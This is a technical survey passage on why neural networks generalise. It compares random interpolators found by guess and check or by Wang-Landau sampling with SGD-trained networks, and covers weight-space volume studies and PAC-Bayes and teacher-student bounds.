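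Values under the original normalisation cannot be compared across widths. A layer that copies its inputs unchanged preserves distances, but its weights have a norm of 5 with 25 units and 10 with 100 units. Dividing by the norm therefore makes the wider network's outputs look half as large, although both layers do the same thing. Networks in the same bin at different widths may have boundaries at very different distances from the training images.

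Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of the Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the lead g(x) can change per unit of change in the image x. Since g is zero on the boundary, an image's distance from the boundary, called its margin, must be at least |g(x)|/L. They estimated L from the steepest slope at any training or test image, which may be too low, so their figure is an approximation rather than a guaranteed minimum. With this normalisation, the accuracy of guessed networks in a fixed bin fell as width increased.

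Since the trend within bins depends on the normalisation, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all the networks that fitted the training data. They varied the size of LeNet from 269 to 43,746 parameters on MNIST, and also tested a fully connected network and a small ResNet. For each training-set size, they found 100 networks with each method and repeated the experiment with four different sets of training images.

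SGD improved with width in every case. Guess and check stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found much larger margins in wider networks, while the margins of random networks hardly grew.

The fit probability also stayed the same as the networks got wider. This is largely the same finding as the constant test accuracy, since by the ratio argument, equal fit probabilities at every training-set size imply equal accuracy on the next example. It is still a useful check because it doesn't depend on the test images or any normalisation. It also shows that adding tens of thousands of parameters did not make random interpolators overfit.

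When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted all of them and generalised well, so narrow networks can represent good solutions. The same weights also fit any smaller training set drawn from the 400, but SGD does not find them when given only the smaller set. Peleg and Hein leave open whether a better optimiser could make narrow networks generalise as well as wide ones.

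### Depth

To study depth, Peleg and Hein started with a five-layer LeNet at a third of its normal width and repeatedly removed the largest layer. On MNIST, this reduced the network from 4,753 parameters to 2,263, then 469, then 198. Guess and check consistently did worse with more layers. Adding layers also made SGD worse on harder tasks, such as telling 3 from 5 or birds from ships, but made little difference on 0 and 7 with LeNet. Because random networks also did worse, Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture. The number of parameters is an unlikely cause, since widening random networks added far more parameters without affecting their performance.

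Deeper networks also had a lower fit probability, which Peleg and Hein interpret as a sign that these networks compute more complex functions. Another possible reason is that extra ReLU layers make constant functions more common, which would lower the fit probability without implying anything about the networks that do fit. The drop in test accuracy is better evidence that depth does harm, because it is measured only on networks that fit.

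Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and deeper networks often generalise very well when there is enough data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) later found that in random networks whose weights can take only two values, generalisation improved with width, while depth had mixed effects. So neither result is a general rule about random interpolators.

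### Starting SGD from a guessed network

Peleg and Hein tested the optimiser's contribution more directly by running SGD from 500 networks that they had found by guess and check for the 16 images of zeros and sevens. These networks already labelled every training image correctly, but their cross-entropy loss was above zero, so SGD still changed their weights.

Mean test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, and almost every network improved. Although these networks started with a perfect fit to the training data, they ended with about the same accuracy and loss as networks that SGD had trained from ordinary random weights.

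When SGD started from a typical interpolator, it moved to a better one. This rules out the possibility that SGD does better only because its usual starting points lead it to a different set of interpolators. Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions SGD finds occupy only a small part of the space of interpolators. Their conclusion is hard to dispute for this task and number of examples.

### How much 16 examples can show

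The same figures support both sides. Random interpolators reach 82.8% accuracy and well-initialised SGD 96.3%, so the architecture accounts for 33 of the 46 percentage points gained over chance. But SGD also cuts the remaining error nearly fivefold, from 17.2% to 3.7%. This network can therefore generalise without SGD's bias, but the bias greatly improves how well it does so.

The volume hypothesis is ambiguous in the same way. These experiments support it at finite width, which the Gaussian process experiments could not do, if it means that most interpolators do much better than chance. Peleg and Hein refuted the other reading, that a typical interpolator does as well as a network trained with SGD, for these small training sets.

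Neither study can show how the two methods compare on thousands of examples, because a small training set does little to separate good functions from mediocre ones. A function that mislabels 2% of images has a 72% chance of fitting 16 random examples, and one that mislabels 20% has a 3% chance. The better function is therefore only about 26 times as likely to fit them. If functions with 20% error fill much more than 26 times as much weight space, most randomly drawn networks that fit the examples will be mediocre. With 128 examples the factor is about 2 × 10^11, so the difference in volume would have to be much larger to outweigh it.

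The 128-image experiment with zeros and sevens gives some evidence about training sets larger than 32 examples. Width and depth had the same effects as before, but this is one of the easier pairs of digits, and the experiment was feasible only because random interpolators do well on it. Guess and check becomes impractical soonest on harder tasks, where the architecture's contribution is more doubtful. Using a different sampling method, Pakman and colleagues found that SGD's advantage over random interpolators generally shrinks as the training set grows from 30 to 600 examples. They consider training set size the main reason earlier studies disagreed.

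## Measuring how much of weight space generalises

Guess and check gives a fair sample of interpolators but is practical only for small, easy training sets. To study hundreds of images in ten classes, researchers have borrowed a method from statistical physics that estimates how much of weight space lies at each level of accuracy.

### What the volume hypothesis claims

The volume hypothesis is that good interpolators fill most of the interpolating weight space. It often includes a second claim, that SGD generalises because it is more likely to end up in a larger region. The first claim could be true even if SGD reached good interpolators for some other reason.

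Pakman and colleagues use the name only for the claim about weight space. They find the test accuracy at which interpolators take up the most weight space and compare it with the accuracy of trained networks. This tests the stricter reading of the hypothesis, that a typical interpolator does about as well as a trained network, not just better than chance.

### The density of states

Of the D training images, let A be the number that a network labels correctly, and let Q be the number of test images it labels correctly. The density of states, g(A, Q), is the volume of weight space that networks with exactly those scores occupy. The term comes from physics, where it means the number of ways to arrange a system at each energy.

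The definition is simplest for a network in which each of the N weights is either +1 or −1. Such a network has 2^N settings, and g(A, Q) is the number of them with scores A and Q. Summing g over all pairs of scores gives 2^N. Pakman and colleagues' smallest network has 75,958 weights and so about 10^22,866 settings.

Interpolators are the settings with A = D. The share of them that get Q test images right is

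g(D, Q) / Σ_q g(D, q)

where the sum runs over all possible test scores q. This is the distribution of test scores that guess and check would produce if anyone could run it for long enough. Only ratios matter here, so it is enough to know g up to a constant factor.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Wang and Landau published their algorithm in 2001 to estimate densities of states that vary over many orders of magnitude. It takes a random walk through weight space, designed to spend equal time at every pair of scores, however few settings have those scores. If g were known, the walk could do this by visiting each setting with a frequency proportional to 1/g for its scores. A pair of scores with g settings would then get g × 1/g = 1 share of the visits, the same as any other pair.

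Since g is not known, the algorithm learns it during the walk. It starts with an estimate of 1 for every pair of scores, an empty tally of visits, and a factor f equal to e, about 2.718. Pakman and colleagues then repeat these steps:

1. Propose flipping the signs of a few weights, typically between three and nine.
2. Calculate the training and test scores of the changed network.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)), using the current estimates of g for the old and new scores. Otherwise, keep the old weights.
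4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current scores by f, and add one visit to their tally.
5. When the tally is nearly even, clear it, replace f with its square root, and continue. A common rule is that the least-visited pair must have at least 80% as many visits as the average pair.

Each visit raises the estimate for the current scores, which makes the walk less likely to return to them. At first f is large, so the estimates change quickly but are imprecise. Pakman and colleagues stop once ln f has fallen to 2^-17, at which point each visit changes an estimate by less than one part in 100,000.

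The acceptance rule balances visits to common and rare scores. Suppose, for example, that 999 settings have common scores, one has a rare score, and every step proposes one of the 1,000 at random. With the correct estimates, the walk always accepts a move to the rare setting, but only one in 1,000 proposals is such a move. From the rare setting, almost every proposal leads back to the common settings, but the walk accepts only one in 999 of them. At each step, the chance of leaving the rare setting is therefore the same as the chance of entering it from a common one, so the walk spends half its time there.

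In a real network, the walk must move gradually from ordinary random weights to an interpolator of hundreds of images. It can do this because it readily accepts moves to rarer scores and usually rejects moves back to more common ones. Guess and check starts again after every failure. If random interpolators stayed 75% accurate as images were added, the ratio argument in the previous section implies that fitting another 300 images would multiply the expected number of draws by 3 × 10^37.

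Unlike pattern search and random greedy search, the Wang-Landau walk samples interpolators in proportion to volume in the long run, because it gives equal weight to all settings with the same scores. In practice, an even tally shows only that the walk has visited every pair of scores about equally often, so the walk could still miss some interpolators if they form separate clusters.

### Small networks where typical solutions beat SGD

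An early application to generalisation, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), found that small networks trained with Adam had much lower test accuracy than the average over all weights with the same training loss. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to larger networks and more tasks, and its final version appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. Entropy here means the logarithm of volume, so a high-entropy state takes up a lot of weight space.

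Changing one weight at a time is too slow for networks with thousands of weights. For these, Yang and colleagues used a version of the algorithm based on molecular dynamics, which treats each weight as the position of an atom and moves all the weights at once. A force pushes the network away from combinations of training loss and test accuracy that the simulation has already visited often. Calculating this force requires gradients, so Yang and colleagues replaced the test accuracy, which changes in jumps, with a smooth approximation. The simulation uses the test labels, which is legitimate for measuring volume, though it would be cheating in training.

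They had to limit the weights to a finite range, since the volume would otherwise be infinite. In a network of width W, they kept each weight between −2/√W and 2/√W, and they report that reasonable changes to this range did not affect the results qualitatively. After tuning SGD's learning rate and batch size, they compared the typical test performance at each training loss with the average over 40 to 200 SGD runs at the same loss.

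| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical network compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of points on two spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Better by a large margin in all eight experiments |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Lower test loss |
| MNIST digits | 250 | 362 | About 76% accuracy, against 68% |
| Electronic band gap of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |
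| Deer or frog, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 43,604 | Better |

The MNIST figures are for a training loss of about 0.04. Yang and colleagues checked them with an ordinary molecular simulation, in which only the training loss acted on the weights and the test labels were not used. The test accuracy slowly rose towards 76%. It rose even among moments with a training loss between 0.04 and 0.041, so a falling loss could not explain all of the improvement.

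In these experiments, the architecture was enough to produce good generalisation, and SGD found networks that generalised somewhat worse than randomly drawn networks with the same loss. However, equal loss does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the experiments with normalised loss showed that networks with the same raw loss can have very different margins if their weights differ in size.

The advantage of typical networks also shrank as the networks got wider. Yang and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers, at widths from 30 to 1,000, on 250 points to predict a number that varies in a spiral pattern. They used Adam for the comparison because SGD did much worse on this task. At width 1,000, with just over a million weights, the advantage had disappeared. For house prices it had almost disappeared at width 100, and for polymers it had disappeared at width 50. Yang and colleagues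 relate this to how very wide networks behave like Gaussian processes.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. They trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, on half of all sums of two numbers modulo 67 (the remainder after dividing by 67), and on two harder formulas. On the two tasks where the network grokked, typical weights with a low training loss generalised far better than the network did during most of its training. Fixing the norm of the weights, which prevents grokking, made the gap much smaller.

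They compare the early, memorising network to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle. On this account, gradient-based training lowers the loss so fast that it first reaches an unusual interpolator, and only later drifts to the common ones that generalise. They found no barrier between the two, meaning that training doesn't have to pass through an intermediate stage with an unusually small volume.

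### Binary networks trained on 30, 300 and 600 images

These results seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein, who found that well-initialised SGD does much better than guess and check. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the guess-and-check experiments used far fewer training examples, and tested whether this explains the difference. They trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with equal numbers of examples from all ten classes, and tested on 10,000 images.

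Their base network has one convolutional layer followed by a hidden layer of 64 units. They also tried a second convolutional layer, and a hidden layer of 128 units. Every weight is either +1 or −1, so the number of possible weight settings is finite and the scale of the weights is fixed.

Gradient descent normally adjusts weights in small steps, which is impossible if a weight has only two values. Pakman and colleagues therefore used BinaryConnect, which stores an adjustable number for each weight and uses only its sign to calculate the output. They trained networks both with SGD and with gradient descent on the full training set, using Adam to set the step sizes.

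To save time, they estimated g only for networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a band ten percentage points wide around the peak, which they had located by trial and error. They ran several walks in parallel on overlapping parts of this band and occasionally swapped networks between them (replica exchange). The slowest case still took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps per walk.

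For the base network on MNIST, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | Typical interpolator | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Typical interpolators do much better than the 10% expected from guessing, even with 30 images, and improve rapidly with more data. But gradient descent still leads them by 13.5 percentage points with 600 images. The next table gives the lead over typical interpolators in percentage points for every network, first for gradient descent and then for SGD.

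| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 11.7 | 13.5 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 / 16.7 | 8.3 / 6.5 | 12.6 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 / 27.1 | 15.4 / 14.9 | 11.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 / 24.6 | 14.4 / 7.3 | 9.1 / 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 / 17.5 | 11.3 / 6.1 | 5.4 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 / 25.6 | 15.5 / 14.9 | 11.5 / 11.7 |

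The lead generally shrinks as the training set grows. It falls in all twelve comparisons from 30 to 300 images, then falls in eight and rises in four from 300 to 600. Three of the four increases are about one point or less, and the fourth, 4.3 points for gradient descent with the deeper network on MNIST, is no larger than the variation between training runs. The lead over typical interpolators is still positive in every comparison at 600 images.

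Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more training images also depends on the measure. The gap in percentage points tends to narrow as both methods approach 100% accuracy, but the ratio of their errors can still grow. For the base network on MNIST, the typical interpolator made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose between 30 and 600 images for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

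The density curves also became narrower with more data, meaning that random interpolators differed less from one another in accuracy. Gradient descent could therefore have a smaller lead and still find networks that are at least as unusual, because a network ten points above the peak of a narrow curve could be rarer than one twenty points above the peak of a wider curve.

Full gradient descent scored higher than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases, so the random choice of small batches cannot explain the lead over typical interpolators. The cause must be something the two methods share, such as following the gradient or the choice of starting point. Binary weights may make the lead look smaller than it would be in ordinary networks, since gradient descent needs a workaround to handle them.

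### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. They place the experiments of Yang and colleagues in the "high sample regime", where one would expect typical interpolators to do well.

The training set sizes do not fit this explanation well. Yang and colleagues used 250 MNIST images and found that typical networks beat SGD by about eight points. Pakman and colleagues used 300 images and found that typical interpolators lost to trained networks by 6.5 to 16.6 points. The spiral classification task had 40 training points, close to the 32 images in the larger guess-and-check experiments, yet typical networks won easily.

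Network size relative to the training set may be a better explanation. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 1.4 weights per training image, whereas Pakman and colleagues' base network had about 250 at a similar training-set size. Networks with few spare weights are often hard to optimise, which could put SGD at a disadvantage.

Trained networks also tend to gain on typical ones as networks get wider, whichever of the two is ahead. Yang and colleagues found that widening the networks reduced or removed the advantage of typical solutions. Peleg and Hein found that width helped SGD but made almost no difference to guess and check. In the binary networks, doubling the width of the hidden layer increased the trained networks' lead in eight of the twelve comparisons.

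This explanation is tentative, because the experiments also differ in their tasks, types of weight and ways of matching networks. Nobody has yet varied both width and the amount of data over a large range in a single set-up. If the explanation is right, the cases in which typical solutions beat SGD provide little evidence about heavily overparameterised networks.

### The volume around a single trained network

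Another group of studies starts from a trained network and measures how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. This takes much less computation than estimating a density of states, and it works for networks with millions of weights.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, compared networks that fit the training data and generalise well with networks that fit it but generalise badly. They produced the bad ones by "poisoning" the training, which meant training the network to label the training set correctly and a second set of images incorrectly. On photographs of house numbers, the normal and the poisoned network both fitted all the training images, but test accuracy was 97.1% for the normal network and 28.2% for the poisoned one.

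They then moved away from each network in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the training loss reached 0.1. The volume of the region within these limits is proportional to the average of r^n, where n is the number of weights in the network. The regions around good networks were at least 10^10,000 times as large as those around bad ones.

The ratio is enormous mainly because weight space has so many dimensions. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used a network with 269,722 weights. Making a region of that network's weight space 9% wider in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10^10,000. A modest difference in width can therefore make bad networks almost impossible to find by chance.

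They also built a task on which this bias should do harm. The red and blue points form nested rings, and a circle between the inner rings separates the colours perfectly. When the gap between these rings was wide, the trained networks learned this circular boundary. When the gap was narrow, any such circle had to pass very close to the training points, so small changes to the weights would cause errors, and the networks learned irregular boundaries around individual red points. This fits the idea that training avoids solutions with a small volume, even when they are simple and correct.

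Scherlis and Belrose improved the method in two ways. First, they replaced ordinary volume with probability under the distribution of the starting weights. This avoids infinite volumes, which arise when a weight has no effect on the output. Second, they corrected a severe underestimate that arose because random sampling almost never finds the few directions in which the region extends furthest. These directions contribute nearly all of the region's volume because r^n depends so strongly on r. They used information that Adam stores during training to sample these directions more often, and adjusted the average to compensate.

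The method can still greatly underestimate the volume, but it rarely overestimates it by much. The chance of overestimating it by a factor of 10^m is at most one in 10^m. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the method estimates that a random draw of the weights would closely match the trained model's behaviour about once in 10^360,000,000 attempts. On CIFAR-10, a poisoned network with 3.4 million weights occupied a smaller region than a normally trained one. The difference appeared only late in training, when the poisoned network began to do much worse on new images.

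Poisoned networks are an extreme comparison because they are deliberately trained to get images wrong. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, instead trained two MNIST networks on correct labels, one with all 60,000 images and the other with only 60. They then measured the size of the region around each network where the loss on those 60 images stayed below 0.1. Both networks fit the 60 images. The one trained on all the images scored about 98% on the test set and the other about 68%, but the region around the worse network was larger.

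A larger region therefore does not always mean better generalisation. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections. They suggest that with only 60 images, SGD fails to find the better network because the region around that network is too small. As data are added, the regions around the poor networks shrink faster than the region around the better one, until the better network has the largest region. In two other tasks, swiss roll (points on interlocking spirals) and modular arithmetic, training on larger datasets sometimes found networks whose regions were not the largest.

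The usual link between large regions and good generalisation did hold when Fan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and varied the training method. Smaller batches gave larger regions and higher test accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

None of these studies measures the same quantity as g(D, Q). Fan and colleagues measured low-training-loss basins, while Scherlis and Belrose mostly measured regions in which the network's outputs stay close to those of the trained network, although Pakman and colleagues describe both as low-training-loss basins. Both studies measure the volume around one network, and only the part that can be reached from it in a straight line without leaving the region. The density of states adds up all interpolators with a given test accuracy, wherever they are in weight space. Suppose one region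 that generalises poorly has a volume of 1,000, and a million regions that generalise well have a volume of 1 each. The largest region generalises poorly, but a random interpolator is almost certain to generalise well.

Grokking may be a real example of good regions being individually smaller but taking up more weight space in total. Fan and colleagues trained a network on sums modulo 97 for 5,000 epochs instead of 500. The training loss barely changed and the test accuracy rose sharply, while the region around the network became steadily smaller. Yet Zhang, Shang and colleagues found that well-generalising solutions to similar problems take up more weight space in total. Both results can be true if there are many more good regions than bad ones. However, the two studies used different networks, and nobody has counted the regions.

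### Is the volume hypothesis a tautology?

Even a perfect estimate of g(D, Q) would leave open why random interpolators generalise. A random interpolator is by definition a random point in the interpolating weight space, so saying that most of that space generalises only restates that random interpolators generalise. Pakman and colleagues raise this objection to their own subject, arguing that volume as a basic explanation is "either tautological or ill-defined".

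The second half of the objection is that how well a network generalises depends not only on the network and its training set but also on the target, meaning the correct labels of the unseen examples. Reversing those labels, as in the no-free-lunch argument, turns good interpolators into bad ones without changing the volume of any region in weight space. The claim that good solutions fill more volume therefore has a definite meaning only for a specified target.

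The hypothesis can still be tested as a prediction about a particular dataset, because g(D, Q) is well defined once the test set is fixed, and measurements can contradict the prediction. The stricter reading could have succeeded for the binary networks, but it failed at every training-set size.

Pakman and colleagues answer their own objection by treating volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, which can be defined without a target function. Suppose the target function has prior probability p. Guess and check then needs at most 1/p draws on average, because it stops when it draws the target, if not earlier. It therefore tries at most about 1/p different functions, and the number of examples needed to rule out the bad ones grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. If the target is simple enough to have a relatively high prior, a modest training set leaves mostly good interpolators.

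On this account, good solutions fill a large volume because the architecture matches the target. Madhow and Wang's proof explicitly requires such a match, since it assumes that a much smaller network can reproduce the target. The reply answers the charge of tautology only for data that suit the network's prior. It also cannot explain why gradient descent did better than typical interpolators in the binary networks, since the prior and the target were the same for both.

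## Proofs that random fitting networks can generalise

Several proofs give conditions under which a random interpolator has low error. A proof can cover every dataset that meets its conditions, whereas estimates of weight space apply only to the networks and datasets measured. The proofs build on a short calculation with the fit probability P(S), the chance that one random draw of the weights fits the whole training set.

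### From the fit probability to an error bound

A function that mislabels a fraction ε of all inputs fits n independent training examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).

Now suppose someone writes down a list of N functions before seeing the training data. The chance that any function on the list has an error above ε and still fits every example is at most N e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

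ε = (ln N + ln 1/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list that fits the data has an error of at most ε. This bound depends on the length of the list only through its logarithm.

Guess and check works its way down a list of this kind. One could draw the random networks in advance, then look at the training data and take the first network that fits. This takes 1/P(S) networks on average, so a random interpolator behaves like a choice from about 1/P(S) candidates, and its error is roughly at most

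(ln 1/P(S) + ln 1/δ) / n

If P(S) = 2^-8000 and n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, then ln 1/P(S) is 5,545, and with δ = 1% the other term is 4.6. The bound is 5,550/60,000, or about 9%. Nobody could find such an interpolator by guessing, but the bound still guarantees that a typical one labels at least about 91% of new examples correctly. For the coin-tossing learner, P(S) is 2^-60,000 and the bound is 69%, which is useless for a task with two classes.

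The bound is only rough because the number of draws varies and depends on the training set. A list 100 times as long is almost certain to be long enough, and it raises the bound in this example by less than 0.01 percentage points. Madhow and Wang compare volumes instead of using a list. Averaged over possible training sets, weights that fit the data (interpolators) but have an error above ε make up at most a fraction e^(−εn) of the weight space. All interpolators make up a fraction P(S). Those with an error above ε are therefore a tiny minority of interpolators once εn is well above ln(1/P(S)).

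### The PAC-Bayes bound and real test errors

PAC-Bayes theory provides a more careful version. It bounds the average error of functions drawn from a distribution that may depend on the data, and the bound gets worse the further that distribution moves from a prior fixed in advance. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) When the distribution is the Bayesian posterior over functions that fit the data, the distance from the prior is exactly ln 1/P(S). In the form that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, the average error ε of random interpolators satisfies

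−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln 1/P(S) + ln 2n/δ) / (n − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. For the example above this gives 8.9%, and for the coin-tossing learner it gives 50%, which is exactly right.

They tested the bound on three image datasets, in which the network had to tell the first five categories from the last five. Each training set had 10,000 images. They estimated P(S) from the Gaussian process and compared the bound with the test error of networks trained until they fit the training set perfectly.

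| Data | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bound ranks the three datasets correctly, and it rose with the true error as Valle Pérez and colleagues randomised more of the training labels. However, it is 1.5 to 6 times the true error, and for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 it is higher than the error from guessing. A bound of 13.4% is still a real achievement, because bounds that depend on the size of the whole class of functions are usually trivial for networks like these. It corresponds to a fit probability of about 10^-620, whereas a learner that guessed labels by tossing a coin would fit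 10,000 of them with a probability of about 10^-3,010.

The bound is unavoidably somewhat loose. By the ratio argument for guess and check, P(S) is a product of the accuracies that random interpolators reach after 0, 1, 2 and more examples. The bound therefore reflects average performance over all of learning, including the early stages, while the test error reflects only performance at the end.

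The test errors in the table come from trained networks, but the bound applies to random interpolators. To connect the two, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the interpolators nearly uniformly. The agreement in trend supports this assumption only modestly, because any reasonable measure of dataset difficulty would rank MNIST as easier than CIFAR-10 and clean labels as easier than random ones.

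### A small network inside a large one

Estimating P(S) can show that a dataset suits an architecture, but not why. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) prove that P(S) must be fairly large if a small network could have produced the labels. They call the small network the teacher and the large one the student. The proof requires only that some setting of the teacher's weights gives the correct label for every input, so nobody has to find or train the teacher.

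Let p be the probability that a student with random weights computes the same function as the teacher. Such a student fits any training set the teacher labels, so P(S) is at least p. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a random interpolator has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever the number of examples exceeds

(ln 1/p + 3 ln 2/δ) / ε

The result holds for δ below 1/5 and p below 1/2. The proof fills the gap in the list argument. At least one of the first (1/p) × ln 1/δ or so random students almost certainly matches the teacher, so guess and check stops by then. The 3 and the 2 come from the extra logarithms.

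The standard PAC-Bayes bound covers the average error of random interpolators. Buzaglo and colleagues show in addition that bad ones are rare. For all but a fraction δ of training sets, the share of interpolators with an error of ε or more is below δ, where

δ = 2 exp(−(εn − ln 1/p) / 6)

If p is 2^-8000 and there are 60,000 examples, fewer than one interpolator in 10^32 has an error of 10% or more. The same formula gives no useful bound for errors of 9.2%, so a small change in the error threshold greatly changes the strength of the guarantee.

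### Counting the copies

The theorem is useful only if p is not too small. To show that it is not, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that every weight takes one of Q values, one of which is zero, and that random weights are uniform over these values. Using a finite set of values has some basis in practice, because computers store numbers with limited precision, although Q is about 4 billion for ordinary 32-bit numbers. The probability of any particular pattern of weights can then be calculated by counting.

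Consider a teacher with three inputs, two hidden units and one output, and a student with five hidden units. Neither has additive bias terms, and Q is 3. The student computes the teacher's function if:

- two of its hidden units have the same six incoming and two outgoing weights as the teacher's
- the other three hidden units have outgoing weights of zero.

That fixes 11 of the student's 20 weights, so p is at least 3^-11, or about 1 in 177,000. The nine incoming weights of the three silenced units can take any values, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 different students that all compute the same function. If a function needs all five hidden units, this construction leaves no weight free. Sampling weights uniformly therefore favours functions that a smaller network can compute.

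The general count works the same way, layer by layer. Let t_l be the number of units in the teacher's layer l and s_l the number in the student's, with layer 0 standing for the inputs. The two networks must have the same depth, and the activation function must output zero for an input of zero, as ReLU does. Each copied unit needs the right weight from every unit in the student's previous layer, either the teacher's value or zero, and the right bias. Summing over the layers gives

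ln 1/p ≤ ln Q × Σ (t_l s_(l−1) + t_l)

The student's width appears here multiplied by the teacher's. Buzaglo and colleagues get a better result for networks in which each unit also has an adjustable scale that multiplies its total input, much as the common technique of batch normalisation does. Setting the scale and the bias of an unwanted unit to zero silences it, whatever its other weights are. The weights leading out of it are then free as well, and the bound becomes

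ln 1/p ≤ ln Q × Σ (t_l t_(l−1) + 2 s_l)

Each student unit now contributes only two numbers to the bound. The table illustrates the difference for a student with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a teacher with two hidden layers of 20 units, and four possible values for each weight. It gives the number of examples that guarantee an error below 10% with 99% probability.

| Basis of the guarantee | Numbers to fix | Examples needed |
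|---|---|---|
| All parameters of the student | 1,787,001 | 24.8 million |
| Copies of the teacher, plain student | 36,721 | 509,000 |
| Copies of the teacher, student with scales | 20,102 | 279,000 |
| All parameters of the teacher | 16,141 | 224,000 |

If the units have scales, learning with the large network and random weights therefore needs only about 25% more examples than the guarantee for the small network requires. Doubling the student's hidden layers to 2,000 units would roughly triple its parameters but raise the requirement only from 279,000 to 334,000 examples. For the plain student, the requirement would rise to 800,000.

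The advantage depends on many settings of the weights giving the same function, much as unused bits make short programs common among random strings. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that if one instead picks uniformly from a list of all valid programs, without unused bits, short programs lose their advantage and the number of examples needed depends on the longest programs allowed.

The same count works for convolutional networks, with channels (sets of units that share weights) in place of units. Buzaglo and colleagues used it to calculate how small a teacher would have to be to account for the actual error of standard networks on ImageNet, with weights stored in two bits. For ResNet18, which misclassifies about 30% of test images, the teacher would have one-eighth as many channels per layer as ResNet18 and about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet50, it would have one-twentieth as many channels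 per layer and about 159,000 parameters.

They consider these sizes non-trivial, and such networks can compute complicated functions. But the teacher has to classify every image correctly, and it is hard to believe that a network an eighth as wide as ResNet18 could do so when ResNet18 itself gets 30% wrong. Buzaglo and colleagues reply that a small network may be able to represent a solution that no standard optimiser can find, so failing to train one is little evidence that no solution exists. The calculation is also only indicative, because the theorem covers two classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

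### Wrong labels in the training set

No teacher of fixed size can fit a training set that contains random mistakes. An interpolator has to reproduce the mistakes, so it must differ from the teacher. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to this case for networks with connection weights of 0 or 1.

They build a network with two parts. One part copies the teacher, and the other outputs 1 on the training examples with flipped labels and 0 on the rest. Two further layers combine the parts, reversing the teacher's answer whenever the second part outputs 1. The main difficulty is making the second part small enough. If a fraction q of the n labels is wrong, it takes about n H(q) bits just to state which ones, where

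H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

Harel and colleagues prove that about n H(q) weights of one bit each are enough, so their construction is close to the smallest possible. The probability that a random network fits the data is then roughly 2^(−n H(q)), apart from a further reduction due to the teacher and the student's spare units. Putting this into the PAC-Bayes formula gives an error of at most 1 − 2^(−H(q)), which is the upper bound they prove when the label mistakes may follow any pattern. When the label mistakes are independent of the inputs, they show that the error itself approaches 2q(1 − q).

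| Wrong labels | Error, independent mistakes | Upper limit, any mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 32.0% | 39.4% |

These errors are measured against test labels with the same share of mistakes, on which the teacher itself would have an error of 5%, 10% or 20%. The formula 2q(1 − q) is the probability that exactly one of two independent events happens when each has probability q, so a random interpolator trained on 10% wrong labels disagrees with the teacher on about 10% of new inputs. The wrong labels affect some of its answers without ruining the others, which researchers call tempered overfitting. Copying the label of the most similar training example also gives about twice the best possible error, so random networks are no better in this respect than a very simple method.

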